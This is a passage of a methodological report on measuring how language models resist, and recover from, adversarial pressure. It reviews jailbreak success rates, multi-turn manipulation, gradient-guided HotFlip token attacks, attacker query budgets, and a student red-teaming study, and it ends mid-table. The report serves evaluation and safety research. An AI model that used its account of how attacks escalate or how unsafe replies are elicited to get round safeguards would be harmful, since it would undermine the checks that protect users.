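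Spread across different wordings of a question differs from run-to-run variability. In *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations*, Jang, Sundriyal and colleagues (2026) studied systems that decide for each question whether to look up documents. When people reworded the questions without changing their meaning, that decision flipped in up to 55% of cases. Jang and colleagues also calculated a coefficient of variation, the formula ecologists use, for the number of searches and model calls across wordings. Because rewording deliberately changes the input, these numbers describe resistance to rewording, mixed with whatever run-to-run variability the system already has. Asking the original question twice more, in the same words, would show how much of the 55% comes from each.

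## Measuring resistance, and what existing robustness scores mix into it

In the ten-turn conversation, one manipulative message lowered the model's score by 40 points. That measures resistance at a single strength of attack. A milder message might have lowered the score by 5 points or by 35, and we can't tell which from this result. Toxicologists deal with the same problem by giving several doses of a poison and plotting the effect of each, and evaluators can do the same with prompts of varying strength.

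### Resistance as a dose-response curve

The evaluator picks one kind of perturbation, prepares versions of increasing strength, and runs each version many times alongside the undisturbed arms. Let *p*(*d*) be the failure rate at dose *d*, and *p*₀ the failure rate with no perturbation. The net effect of the dose is

*E*(*d*) = (*p*(*d*) − *p*₀) / (1 − *p*₀)

This is the share of otherwise successful runs that fail at that dose, assuming the perturbation doesn't also turn failures into successes. Toxicologists call this calculation Abbott's formula and use it to correct for animals that would have died without the poison.

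An evaluator who counts changed answers instead of failures can use the stochastic floor in place of *p*₀. If the floor is 35% and 60% of runs differ after a perturbation, the net effect is 38%. Failure rates are safer for yes/no outcomes, because subtracting the floor from those can cancel a real effect.

Two numbers summarise most curves. The *half-effect dose*, *D*₅₀, is the dose at which the net effect reaches 50%. The steepness, *h*, describes how suddenly the model gives way. A common equation for such curves combines them:

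*E*(*d*) = *d*ʰ / (*d*ʰ + *D*₅₀ʰ)

Suppose that two models each fail in 4% of undisturbed runs, and that the dose is the number of manipulative sentences in a message.

| Manipulative sentences | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual model, failure rate | 20% | 32% | 52% | 66% | 80% |
| Gradual model, net effect | 17% | 29% | 50% | 65% | 79% |
| Abrupt model, failure rate | 4% | 6% | 52% | 97% | 99% |
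| Abrupt model, net effect | 0% | 2% | 50% | 97% | 99% |

Both models have a half-effect dose of four sentences, but *h* is about 1 for the gradual model and about 5 for the abrupt one. The abrupt model would therefore rank far ahead in a test that used only two-sentence attacks and far behind in one that used only eight-sentence attacks. As with Holling's ball near the rim of the cup, mild tests of the abrupt model are almost no help in predicting the effect of a stronger push.

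Near the midpoint of the curve, 100 runs at each dose give a margin of error of about ten percentage points. But few developers would accept a model that fails half the time, so for safety the dose that causes a 1% or 5% net effect may matter more. That dose takes more runs to find, because rare failures take hundreds of runs to detect. If even the strongest dose tested doesn't reach 50%, the evaluator can report only that *D*₅₀ is higher than that dose.

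The shape of a curve depends on which variable is scored. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) corrupted 300 passages of text at three rates and gave them to GPT-2, a small model from 2019. They measured how much of the model's output changed, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the model's error in predicting the text, which was 3.92 without corruption.

| Perturbation | Output changed at 5%, 30%, 50% | Prediction error at 5%, 30%, 50% |
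|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 0.54, 0.88, 0.93 | 6.10, 7.21, 6.73 |
| Random tokens | 0.18, 0.58, 0.67 | 4.81, 8.57, 10.24 |
| Synonyms | 0.13, 0.42, 0.54 | 4.21, 5.43, 6.07 |
| Shuffled tokens | 0.11, 0.39, 0.51 | 4.37, 6.02, 6.93 |

(A token is a word or part of a word that a model reads and writes.) Random characters changed the output most at every dose. They also raised prediction error most at 5%, but by 30% random tokens raised it more, and the error from random characters then fell as the dose rose further. The doses aren't equivalent, because replacing 5% of characters damages about 23% of five-letter words and so alters far more words than replacing 5% of tokens does.

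A stronger perturbation doesn't always do more harm. *Prompt PerturbAItions* (2026) tested seven models with increasingly toxic prompts and reports that accuracy loss grew with toxicity in only four of them. An evaluator who tests only one mild and one strong perturbation and interpolates between them could miss a dip or a reversal.

### A graded test with seven kinds of perturbation

*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, August 2026) presents one of the most complete graded tests. A language model wrote altered versions of 100 grade-school maths problems, using seven families of changes at five levels of severity. Six of the families leave the correct answer unchanged. The seventh makes the problem unanswerable, so the model being tested should refuse or point out what is wrong. Automatic checks rejected 1,200 of the 5,673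 candidates, leaving 4,473 tests.

Golsefid assigns each test the severity it turned out to have, which may differ from the severity requested. If the generator aims for level 3 and produces a level 2 change, the test counts as level 2. For five of the families, severity depends on the share of the text that changed,

1 − 2*M*/*T*

where *M* is the number of matching characters and *T* is the combined length of the original and altered texts. For conflicting instructions, it depends on wording, from a mild "perhaps" at level 1 to a false administrator's override at level 5. Both scales describe the force applied and not the damage done, as Donohue and colleagues' definition of magnitude requires.

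The main result for each family is a *Collapse Point*, the lowest level at which accuracy falls below 80% of the model's own baseline.

| | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline accuracy | 98% | 94% | 89% | 72% |
| Paraphrase | none | none | none | none |
| Typing noise | none | none | none | 2 |
| Formatting | none | none | none | none |
| Irrelevant sentences | none | none | 1 | none |
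| On-topic padding | none | none | 3 | none |
| Conflicting instructions | 5 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Unanswerable problems | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |

GPT-4o mini collapsed at the lowest level of irrelevant sentences, while Phi-4-mini, which is weaker on the plain problems, never did. These models are old by now, but the pattern is a good argument for testing families separately, because an average over families would hide it.

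Golsefid also plots accuracy averaged over all seven families. It falls from 98% to 65% for o4-mini and from 94% to 46% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with most of the loss at level 5. This curve is harder to interpret because the five levels of the unanswerable family are different types of problem, not increasing doses. The models correctly handled 92–95% of problems with missing information (level 1). On problems with an impossible premise (level 5), Phi-4-mini handled 47% correctly and the other models only 7–8%. Golsefid attributes the sharp drop to these impossible premises, so it shouldn't be read as a threshold beyond which increasing pressure makes models fail.

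Another weakness of the Collapse Points for unanswerable problems is that they compare a model's ability to spot a bad question with its accuracy on ordinary arithmetic. Phi-4-mini seems to collapse only at level 5, but it has the lowest baseline and therefore the lowest threshold, at 58%. No model handled more than 74% of the level 3 problems, so Phi-4-mini would also have collapsed by level 3 under o4-mini's threshold of 78%.

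The undisturbed problems had three runs each and the altered versions had only one, so the test can't separate the effect of a perturbation from run-to-run variability on individual problems. Averages over many problems are steadier, and a 20% loss is large enough that most of the Collapse Points are probably real. Golsefid's *Stability* score averages accuracy across tests, giving more weight to heavily altered ones. Despite its name, it measures resistance, not how much answers vary between runs.

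### How researchers define robustness

The survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Mishra, 2025) defines robustness as a model's ability to maintain consistent performance, reliability and intended behaviour despite variations in inputs, contexts or data. Its dimensions of robustness include resistance to attacks, tolerance of rephrased prompts, and consistency of outputs. The definition mostly concerns resistance, with variability included under consistency. It does not cover recovery, in which a model fails and then returns to acceptable behaviour.

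One of the measures they list is a *consistency rate*, the share of pairs of answers that agree when the evaluator varies the prompt or the random seed. Pairs that differ only in seed measure variability, while pairs that differ in prompt measure both resistance and variability. An evaluator can calculate the two rates separately from the same data, but if they pool them, they can't tell whether the change of prompt or random variation caused the disagreement.

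Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, defines robustness more narrowly, as the probability that a decision stays the same under small changes to the input. This is close to resistance as defined here. Maloyan applies the definition to deterministic decisions, which never change without a perturbation, so the stochastic floor is zero by assumption. Hosted models usually aren't deterministic, even at temperature 0.

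Some benchmarks use the vocabulary of recovery for measures of resistance. *TrustMH-Bench* (2026), which tests models on mental health tasks, applies perturbations at three intensities and calls the resulting difference in performance a "Resilience Gap". The gap is between performance with and without noise in the input, so it measures what ecologists call resistance rather than return to a reference state.

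### What each common score captures

The table lists five common scores, with a comparison that would make each one easier to interpret.

| Score | What it mainly measures | What it mixes in | Useful comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Resistance at one dose | Failures that happen without an attack; variability if the attacker can retry | The plain request, with the same number of tries |
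| Accuracy ratio under paraphrase | Resistance of the average | Gains that cancel losses | Changes on each prompt, beside two undisturbed runs |
| Worst case over variants | Resistance to the most harmful variant | Variability | The worst of an equal number of identical prompts |
| Success anywhere in a multi-turn attack | Persistence | Length of the conversation | Failure rate at each turn |
| Success under injected faults | The final outcome | Resistance and recovery together | A log of each fault and what the agent did next |

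**Attack success rate.** If a model complies with 5% of harmful requests asked plainly and 12% of them under attack, its attack success rate is 12%. That rate is useful for estimating how often users could get harmful answers, but the attack itself contributed only about 7 percentage points. Retries also raise the rate, because a request that succeeds 2% of the time has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent tries. An attack that seems powerful after 50 attempts may therefore be exploiting run-to-run variability.

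**Accuracy ratio under paraphrase.** Dividing accuracy on altered prompts by accuracy on the originals gives a ratio near 1 when overall accuracy barely changes. But if ten answers go from right to wrong and ten from wrong to right, the ratio is exactly 1 even though 20 answers changed. In *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026), misinformation added to prompts lowered accuracy by 7.2 percentage points on average, while between 9% and 38% of answers flipped.

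Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Is Stability, Not Accuracy*, avoid this cancellation by scoring each prompt separately. They tested 11 models on prompts from six datasets, varying politeness, punctuation, length and sentence form. For each prompt they took the root mean square of the changes, so a gain on one variant can't offset a loss on another. They found that no model was equally stable on every measure, and that switching datasets could reverse the ranking of models.

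They test whether the change exceeds a fixed tolerance, 5% of the measure's range in the main results, instead of a floor measured from repeated runs. A fixed tolerance is unsafe for comparing wording even at temperature 0, because Atil and colleagues found that the text often changes between identical runs.

Ratios also depend heavily on the choice of perturbation. In *EVALOOOP*, Fang, Ding and colleagues (2025) gave 13 models programming problems in capital letters, with added labels, or with wordy instructions.

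| Model | Original | Capitals | Labels | Wordy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Coder 7B | 65% | 29% | 1% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 32B | 76% | 76% | 75% | 55% |
| Codestral 22B | 61% | 65% | 71% | 67% |

DeepSeek Coder almost completely failed when the prompt had labels but coped with wordy instructions, while Qwen2.5 Coder did the reverse. Fang and colleagues conclude that such attacks are a biased way to compare models and propose a different score. A model alternately writes code and describes it, and the score is the average number of loops before the code fails its tests. In this report's terms, the score measures persistence. It is useful but doesn't replace the table, because a developer whose users write wordy prompts needs to know that Qwen2.5 Coder handles them badly.

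**Worst case over variants.** *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) scores a code model by its worst result across several altered versions of each problem. The measured drop grew as the number of versions rose from one to ten, and the paper recommends five to balance computation against the strength of the test. Taking the worst result also counts chance failures. If a model fails 10% of the time at random, its worst-case accuracy over five versions would be 59% even if the alterations had no effect. Testing the model on five identical copies of the original problem would reveal these chance failures.

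**Success anywhere in a multi-turn attack.** Many tests of long conversations count an attack as successful if the model gives an unsafe reply on any turn. If a model that is behaving acceptably has a constant chance *r* of starting to behave unacceptably on each turn (the *onset rate*), the chance of at least one failure in *n* turns is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ. With an onset rate of 5%, the chance of failure is 23% after five turns and 64% after twenty, so scores from tests of different lengths aren't comparable. Like other attack success rates, the score also doesn't distinguish a single bad reply from a lasting change.

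In *Adversarial Moral Stress Testing of Large Language Models*, Jamshidi, Khomh and colleagues (2026) score every round instead. They add a new pressure each time, such as urgency or a conflict of interest, and measure drift as the distance between the risk scores of consecutive replies. This shows when behaviour changes, which a single verdict on the whole conversation can't. But the distance has no direction, so drift includes improvements as well as ordinary turn-to-turn variability. An undisturbed conversation of the same length would show how much of the drift comes from the pressure. The design can't measure recovery because the pressure never stops.

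### Twelve measures of agent reliability

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, go further than most in separating properties. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. They used the 165 tasks in GAIA's validation set, which require web browsing, working with files and several steps of reasoning. They also used the 26 airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer service simulation, that earlier researchers had found free of errors. Each agent attempted each task five times, at temperature 0 where the model allowed it.

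They calculated twelve metrics in four groups.

| Group | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome; same mix of actions; same order of actions; similar use of resources |
| Robustness | Accuracy ratio with tool faults; with changed data formats and tool interfaces; with rephrased instructions |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate; whether it is higher on tasks that succeed; a Brier score combining both |
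| Safety | Share of tasks without a rule violation; severity of the violations |

An overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and the Brier score. It leaves out safety because an average could conceal rare but catastrophic failures.

Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability, which improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Outcome consistency remained low across all the models. From run to run, agents repeated the same types of action more reliably than they repeated the order of those actions. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they can solve a task in more ways.

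#### The consistency formula

Let *p̂* be the share of an agent's five attempts at a task that succeed. Outcome consistency is the average over tasks of

(2*p̂* − 1)²

The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails. Four successes in five give 0.36, and three in five give 0.04. Expanding the square gives 1 − 4*p̂*(1 − *p̂*), or one minus four times the variance between runs of the same task. The score therefore measures variability as this report defines it, and separating variability from accuracy is an improvement on reporting success rates alone.

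With only five runs, though, the formula makes agents look more consistent than they are. An agent with a 50% chance of success on each attempt should score 0, but scores calculated from five runs average 0.2. Replacing the 4 in the expanded formula with 5 removes this bias.

Accuracy also limits how low the score can go. If an agent's average success rate is *a*, its true outcome consistency can't be below (2*a* − 1)². An agent that solves 10% of tasks must score at least 0.64, while one that solves 50% can score anything from 0 to 1. A small model could therefore look consistent because it reliably fails. Rabanser and colleagues offer the same explanation for models that become more consistent on harder tasks. Reliable failure may also explain part of the pattern with model size, although it doesn't apply to their measures of actions and resource use. Comparing models of similar accuracy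 would help separate the two explanations.

#### The robustness formula

Each robustness metric divides accuracy under a perturbation by baseline accuracy and caps the result at 1:

*R* = min(Acc_perturbed / Acc_baseline, 1)

The cap hides improvements. In Fang and colleagues' test, Codestral's accuracy rose from 61% to 71% when the prompt had labels. The cap would reduce that ratio of 1.16 to 1, so the robustness score would show no change even though the model's behaviour had changed considerably. A smaller problem is that the cap makes the average fall slightly short of 1 when a perturbation has no effect. Chance will put the uncapped ratio above 1 about as often as below it, and the cap lowers the results above 1 to 1 but leaves those below it unchanged.

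Scores for faults and changed formats were near the maximum for most models, while scores for rephrased instructions varied widely. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that models handle real technical failures well but remain vulnerable to superficial rewording. They defined several strengths of rewording and of format change, but their main results use only one strength of each, so those results don't show how scores change as the strength increases. The contrast between faults and rewording could also arise if the fault test was milder than the rewording test.

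The fault score also merges resistance and recovery. Rabanser and colleagues describe a robust agent as one that handles tool errors through retries or fallbacks. An agent that hits a timeout, tries again and finishes the task therefore gets the same credit as one whose work the fault never disrupted. Suppose a fault disrupts a share *q* of the tasks an agent would otherwise complete, and the agent recovers in a share *r* of those. The accuracy ratio is then

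1 − *q*(1 − *r*)

An agent could score 0.95 because faults rarely disrupt it, even if it never recovers when they do (*q* = 0.05, *r* = 0). Another agent could get the same score if faults disrupt it half the time but it nearly always recovers (*q* = 0.5, *r* = 0.9). More reliable tools would help the first agent most, while the second needs enough time and tool calls left to retry. Measuring recovery separately requires a record of when each fault occurred.

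The published method gives another reason to be careful with the near-ceiling scores. It injects a fault into 20% of tool calls, but the pseudocode shows the testing software retrying the call up to three times before the agent sees anything. These retries succeed with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. The share of calls on which the agent sees a fault is therefore

0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021

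or about 2%. In a task with ten tool calls, an agent would have a 19% chance of seeing at least one fault, compared with 89% if every injected fault reached it. If the experiments followed the pseudocode, the high scores partly reflect how seldom agents had anything to recover from.

#### The case for their division

Rabanser and colleagues took their four groups from safety engineering. They surveyed standards for aviation, nuclear power, cars, railways and industrial plants, and found the same concerns under different names. Flight software must behave the same way every time, sensors must work in extreme temperatures, engineers must know how a reactor can fail, and the worst failures must be the rarest. In these industries, a system is robust if it degrades gracefully in bad conditions, and it matters less whether it does so by resisting the disturbance or by recovering from it.

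They don't claim that their division is the only correct one. Classical engineering defines reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. They argue that this definition can't yet apply to agents, because nobody has agreed on what counts as a failure, which tasks an agent will face or what its operating conditions are. They offer their metrics as a practical start while that work continues. They also reject the objection that capable models will automatically be reliable, since that is true only when accuracy is perfect.

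This is a good argument for using their scores as a summary when deciding whether to use an agent. A customer who wants a refund doesn't care whether the agent's first database query timed out. The summary is less useful to an engineer trying to improve the agent, who needs to know which part failed. Safety engineering has a measure of recovery, the mean time to repair, but Rabanser and colleagues exclude it because they consider it a property of the infrastructure that runs the model. That makes sense for a server outage, but it makes less sense when an agent has to notice and correct its own mistake, because the agent's behaviour then determines how long the repair takes.

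### Attackers who choose their own dose

Measuring a dose-response curve requires the evaluator to control the dose, but a determined attacker studies the model's replies and changes the attack until something works. If the attacker can always look for a better sentence, a half-effect dose measured in sentences seems meaningless.

Chan and colleagues provide direct evidence for this objection. They compared random token replacements with replacements chosen by HotFlip, a method that uses the model's internal gradients to find damaging substitutions. With up to 5% of tokens replaced, HotFlip raised GPT-2's prediction error by 1.46 and random replacement raised it by 0.89. With up to 30%, the increases were 7.11 and 4.60. HotFlip also did more damage in the five other models at both rates. Both methods made the same number of edits at the same positions, so Chan and colleagues could attribute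 the difference to the choice of replacement tokens.

The effort an attacker still needs to find those tokens can serve as the dose. When HotFlip tried only one candidate at each position, GPT-2's prediction error at the 30% rate was 8.91. With 100 candidates, the error was 11.65. Each extra candidate added about 0.22 at first but only about 0.01 between 50 and 100. These models are small and the attack is simple, so attacks on current systems may not level off in the same way.

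For a hosted model, the evaluator can measure an attacker's effort in queries, money or hours of expert time. Suppose an automated attacker succeeds on 9% of harmful requests within 10 queries, 31% within 100 and 58% within 1,000. Interpolating on a logarithmic scale puts the midpoint, where half the requests succeed, at roughly 500 queries. If no attack reaches half the requests within the largest budget, the midpoint is above that budget. The evaluator can also resend one fixed attack the same number of times. If that works nearly as often, the attacker's success comes mostly from run-to-run variability rather than from what it learns.

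As Maloyan notes, the attack success rate estimates vulnerability only to a fixed family of attacks. A budget curve is therefore an optimistic estimate of resistance, because a better attacker may need fewer queries. Evaluators should state which methods the attacker used, whether it could see the model's weights or only its replies, and whether it could adapt to new defences. Adaptation matters because an attacker tuned to last year's filter may fail against this year's even if the new filter is no harder to beat.

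## Measuring recovery in conversations and text loops

One objection is that measuring recovery makes sense for forests and fisheries but not for a language model without lasting memory, because such a model always recovers. The conversation never changes the weights, so opening a new chat brings back exactly the model that existed before the attack.

The objection is right about the weights, but what an attack displaces in a conversation is the context. Kaplanski describes the process in two steps. The model samples an output *Y* from the current context *X*, and then an update rule *N* builds the next context:

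*Y*ₜ ~ *P*(· | *X*ₜ)

*X*ₜ₊₁ = *N*(*X*ₜ, *Y*ₜ)

The weights and instructions fix *P*, the probabilities of different outputs. The surrounding software sets the update rule, which may keep the whole transcript, keep only the latest part, or replace everything with a summary. A disturbance can persist in *X* while *P* stays the same. Recovery therefore depends on both the model and the update rule, so the same model might recover in one product but not in another.

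In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models the same questions before and after a task, without altering the weights, to measure how much context alone can change their answers. After ten rounds of debate with another model, GPT-5 (released in 2025) changed its stated position on 54.7% of questions about safety and moral dilemmas, and Claude Sonnet 4 (also 2025) on 24.9%. Some of these changes may be run-to-run variability.

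A reset replaces the displaced context with a new one. This may be the right decision, but it doesn't show whether the original conversation would have recovered by itself. A reset also discards the user's work, and people are unlikely to reset a conversation if they haven't noticed that it went wrong. Some products carry memories from one chat to the next, so a new chat may not be a complete reset. An evaluator can test what a reset achieves, but should report the result separately from recovery within the conversation.

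### Return, time to return, completeness and relapse

A recovery test follows the pulse arm of the four-arm design after the perturbation has stopped. The evaluator must first define "displaced" and "returned". With a yes/no score, a run is displaced when a reply is unsafe. With a score from 0 to 100, the evaluator can call a run displaced when its score is more than, say, two standard deviations from the average of the undisturbed runs at the same turn.

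| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Return probability | Share of displaced runs that return within a stated number of turns |
| Time to return | Median number of turns from displacement to return |
| Completeness | 1 − *G*(*t*)/*G*(0), where *G* is the gap between undisturbed and disturbed scores |
| Relapse | Share of returned runs that become displaced again before the test ends |

Completeness, which was 85% in the ten-turn conversation, is useful only when the initial gap is much larger than the ordinary variation between runs. If the manipulation lowered the score by two points, chance could make the recovery look like 0% or 200%.

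A single safe reply is weak evidence of recovery because judges make mistakes. Suppose a model gives five unsafe replies in a row and the judge mislabels 20% of unsafe replies as safe. If the judge labels the first reply correctly, there is a 59% chance that it labels at least one of the other four safe, and the evaluator will record a recovery that never happened. Requiring two safe replies in a row cuts that chance to about 10%.

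Variability can also look like recovery. If a model has a 40% chance of an unsafe reply on every turn, whatever came before, a safe reply will follow 60% of its unsafe ones. The evaluator would record quick recoveries although the model had never left its usual behaviour. The evaluator can test for this by comparing the rate of unsafe replies after an unsafe reply with the rate after a safe one. If the two rates are equal, earlier failures don't affect later replies, and the pattern is variability. If the rate is higher after an unsafe reply, the failures do persist, but the cause may be that some conversations have harder questions than others.

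Studying only the runs that scored badly after the perturbation creates a related problem. Some of them scored badly by chance and would probably have improved on the next turn anyway, an effect called regression to the mean. The evaluator can estimate its size by selecting undisturbed runs whose scores dipped equally far at the same turn and measuring how quickly those scores rise. Comparing averages over all the runs in each arm avoids the problem because it involves no selection.

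#### Runs that end before they return

Many conversations end before the model has recovered. Suppose 20 conversations each contain an unsafe reply, and the evaluator follows each one for up to three more turns.

| Turns after the unsafe reply | Still displaced beforehand | Return on this turn | End without returning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 6 | 4 |
| 2 | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 4 |

Ten of the 20 conversations return. Counting the unfinished ones as failures gives a return probability of 50%, and leaving them out gives 100%. Medical researchers have the same difficulty with patients who leave a trial early, and they commonly use the *Kaplan–Meier* method, which counts each patient for as long as the researchers can observe them. Here, the chance of remaining displaced for all three turns is

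(14/20) × (7/10) × (4/5) = 0.39

so the estimated return probability within three turns is 61%. After two turns, 49% of runs are still displaced, which makes the median time to return two turns.

This method assumes that the conversations that stopped early would have recovered at the same rate as the others. That assumption fails if attackers leave as soon as they succeed, because the conversations that end early may be those where the model is most badly displaced. In that case, the evaluator can report only that the return probability is between 50% and 100%. It is better to fix the number of turns in advance and continue every conversation to the end.

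#### Return within one reply

A model can also go wrong and recover inside a single reply, for example by starting to answer a dangerous question and then refusing. The same reasoning applies, because the text the model has already written is part of the input for each new piece of text. An evaluator can score the reply sentence by sentence and count the sentences between the first unsafe one and the return to safe text. A single verdict on the whole reply can't distinguish a model that stops after one unsafe sentence from one that finishes the answer. The amount of unsafe text also matters, since a refusal at the end doesn't remove instructions the user has already read.

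### Displacement in recursive text loops

Kaplanski's text loops give the most detailed measurements of displacement and return. The main experiment used gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and a partial replication used gpt-4.1-nano, from 2025. The model continued a text for 30 steps. After each step, the software added the output to the context and kept only the latest 12,000 characters. At step 15, Kaplanski inserted between 20 and 400 tokens from a late stage of a different loop, so the insertion resembled text the model might have written. There were 200 runs for each insertion length.

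To decide where a loop had gone, Kaplanski converted the last 4,000 characters of context into a list of numbers representing their content and sorted these lists into 12 clusters of similar text. The clusters reflect subject and style, not safety.

After a 400-token insertion, 67% of the loops ended in a different cluster from their undisturbed twins. Kaplanski calls this *raw switching*. The stochastic floor was 34.7%, so the net difference was about 32 percentage points. Raw switching doesn't show whether the insertion displaced a loop immediately, or whether a displaced loop later returned. To find out, Kaplanski compared each loop's cluster just before the insertion, just after it and at the end.

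| Loops given 400 tokens | Number |
|---|---|
| All loops | 200 |
| Changed cluster at the insertion | 69 |
| Of these, stayed in the new cluster | 32 |
| Of these, returned to the original cluster | 13 |
| Of these, ended in a third cluster | 24 |

Only 19% of the visibly displaced loops had returned by the end. Another 24 had left the new cluster but moved somewhere else, so an evaluator who checked only whether loops had left the new cluster would have counted 54% as recovered. The table also shows that raw switching is a poor measure of displacement. About 134 loops ended in a different cluster from their twins, and at least 65 of them had not changed cluster at the insertion. Some of those may have drifted slowly because of the inserted text, and others would have ended up in a different cluster by chance.

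#### Does a longer memory make displacement last?

Kaplanski reports that about 36% of loops with the 12,000-character limit underwent lasting escape, meaning that they changed cluster at the insertion and ended outside the original cluster. When the software kept the full history, 75–80% did. The rate was lower with the limit because the limited loop deletes the inserted text after 10 to 15 more steps, and the text can then no longer influence the model.

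That explanation is plausible, but the comparison is weaker than it looks. The 36% comes from 400 tokens and the 75–80% from 1,500 or more, and Kaplanski tested the larger token counts only with the full history. The 36% also conflicts with the counts above, in which 56 of 200 loops (28%) made a lasting escape. That share could not have exceeded 34.5%, the share of loops that changed cluster at the insertion.

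At the same dose of 400 tokens, the two kinds of loop compare as follows.

| | Limited memory | Full history |
|---|---|---|
| Changed cluster at the insertion | 34.5% | 68% |
| Changed cluster and ended outside the original one | 28% | 53% |
| Share of displaced loops that ended outside the original cluster | 81% | 78% |

Nearly all the difference arises at the insertion, before the memory limit could have had much effect. By Kaplanski's figures, the context held about 10,000 characters at that point, and inserting 400 tokens added roughly 1,600, still within the limit. Displaced loops stayed away from their original cluster about equally often with either memory. The clusters may have differed between the two experiments, which would change how many loops seemed to jump. A cleaner test would use the same clusters and doses for both kinds of memory.

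Another of Kaplanski's experiments gives better evidence that the context stores the displacement. In a smaller set of loops, with 50 runs per condition, raw switching was 70% when 200 inserted tokens stayed in the context and 36% when the software removed them after one step. With 80 tokens, the figures were 54% and 40%. The 36% is almost the same as the 35% floor from the main experiment, but its 95% confidence interval is 24% to 50%, so a modest lasting effect is still possible. Even so, the difference between keeping and removing the tokens supports treating a message that stays in the transcript as a press.

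#### The overwrite artefact

Some software replaces the context with the model's latest output instead of adding to it. Kaplanski tested two such loops, one that paraphrased its text at each step and one that summarised and negated it. After an insertion, 94–100% of runs ended in a different cluster from matched runs without one, so the loops seem almost unable to withstand insertions.

The result comes mostly from the update rule. The inserted text replaced the model's output, and the software then used it as the entire next context. Nothing remained of the earlier loop, so the test in effect started a new loop from the inserted text. When the model could see the inserted text for one step but its own output became the next context, switching fell to 12–32%.

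An evaluator could make the same mistake with an assistant that periodically replaces its history with a summary. If the summary includes an attacker's text but omits the original instructions, later failures are little evidence of how well the model resists or recovers from hostile text. The developer should fix the summary step. The evaluator could separate failures caused by the summary from those caused by the model by running the test once with the attacker's text stored and once with it shown and then removed.

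#### When to take the final measurement

Kaplanski also extended some full-history loops from 30 steps to 80. After 2,000 inserted tokens, the share of loops in the cluster they had jumped to was 31% at the end of the first measurement and 46% at the end of the longer run. A loop can leave a cluster and come back, which a measurement at a single step can miss, so it is safer to report the share of runs in each state at every step.

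Whether a loop returned depended on the content of the inserted text as well as its length. At doses of 1,500 to 3,000 tokens, 74–79% of loops showed lasting escape when the insertion joined several different passages, compared with 54–58% when it repeated one passage. Kaplanski suggests that repetition gives the model a clearer signal to recover from. A recovery rate measured with one kind of text therefore doesn't apply to every text of the same length.

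### Recovery after unsafe replies

Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Mistakes*, looked for recovery in conversations where people tried to make Minerva-7B, a small 2024 model trained with a focus on Italian, behave unsafely. Forty-eight master's students had two hours to attack it, and the analysis covers 2,454 turns from 597 of their conversations.

The safety classifier Llama Guard 3 labelled each message. Sorokoletova and colleagues define recovery as the first safe reply after an unsafe one. They call it *absolute* if every later reply is also safe and *temporary* if another unsafe reply follows. They also record whether the user's message at the moment of recovery was safe. This distinction is useful because refusing while an attack continues is harder than giving a safe answer to a harmless question.

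They ran the analysis with two sizes of Llama Guard.

| | 1-billion-parameter judge | 8-billion-parameter judge |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with an unsafe reply | 33.8% | 32.3% |
| Conversations with a recovery | 14.6% | 11.1% |
| Conversations with several recoveries | 3.2% | 0.8% |
| Average unsafe turns before a recovery | 1.63 | 2.14 |
| Average safe turns after a recovery | 3.69 | 2.34 |

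The two judges found nearly the same number of unsafe conversations but differed on how many of those recovered. Dividing the second row by the first gives a recovery rate of 43% for the smaller judge and 34% for the larger one. The gap is wider for hateful content. Both judges found about the same number of recoveries there (28 and 27), but one judge measured an average of 1.25 unsafe turns before recovery and 5.81 safe turns afterwards, while the other measured 2.63 and 2.28.

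This sensitivity is unsurprising because one changed label mid-conversation can split an unsafe stretch in two or join two stretches together. The smaller judge agreed with human labels on 77% of conversations and the larger one on 70%. The comparison is rough because the human labels record whether the attack succeeded overall, while the judges mark a conversation unsafe if any reply is unsafe. Sorokoletova and colleagues call their results preliminary and ask for human labels on every turn.

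A larger problem for estimating recovery is that the students usually moved to a new task once they thought an attack had worked, so many displaced conversations stopped before the model could recover. Conversations averaged about four turns overall, but those with a recovery averaged almost ten, partly because a longer conversation has more chances to contain one. Even if every label from the smaller judge were correct, 43% would be only a lower bound on the share of failures eventually followed by a safe reply.

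The averages in the table don't rule out simple variability either. If a model gave an unsafe reply 39% of the time regardless of what came before, its unsafe stretches would average 1.63 turns, the same as the smaller judge's figure. Comparing the risk of an unsafe reply after a safe reply with the risk after an unsafe one would help distinguish the two explanations, and the labels already collected are enough to do this.

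### Long conversations under constant pressure

Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, followed conversations for much longer. They tested OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B (2025), Meta's Llama 3.2 3B (2024) and Google's newer Gemma 4 26B. A second copy of each model played a persistent user with a fixed harmful goal involving either medical advice or weapons. They counted every message from either side as one step of *depth*, so a conversation of depth 101 contains 51 replies from the model.

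The short test generated two versions of every message up to depth 11 and scored every branch. The long test consisted of 2,500 unbranched conversations per model and goal. Llama Guard 4 classified each reply as safe or unsafe.

| Model and goal | Safe at depth 1 | Safe at depth 11 | Safe at depth 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
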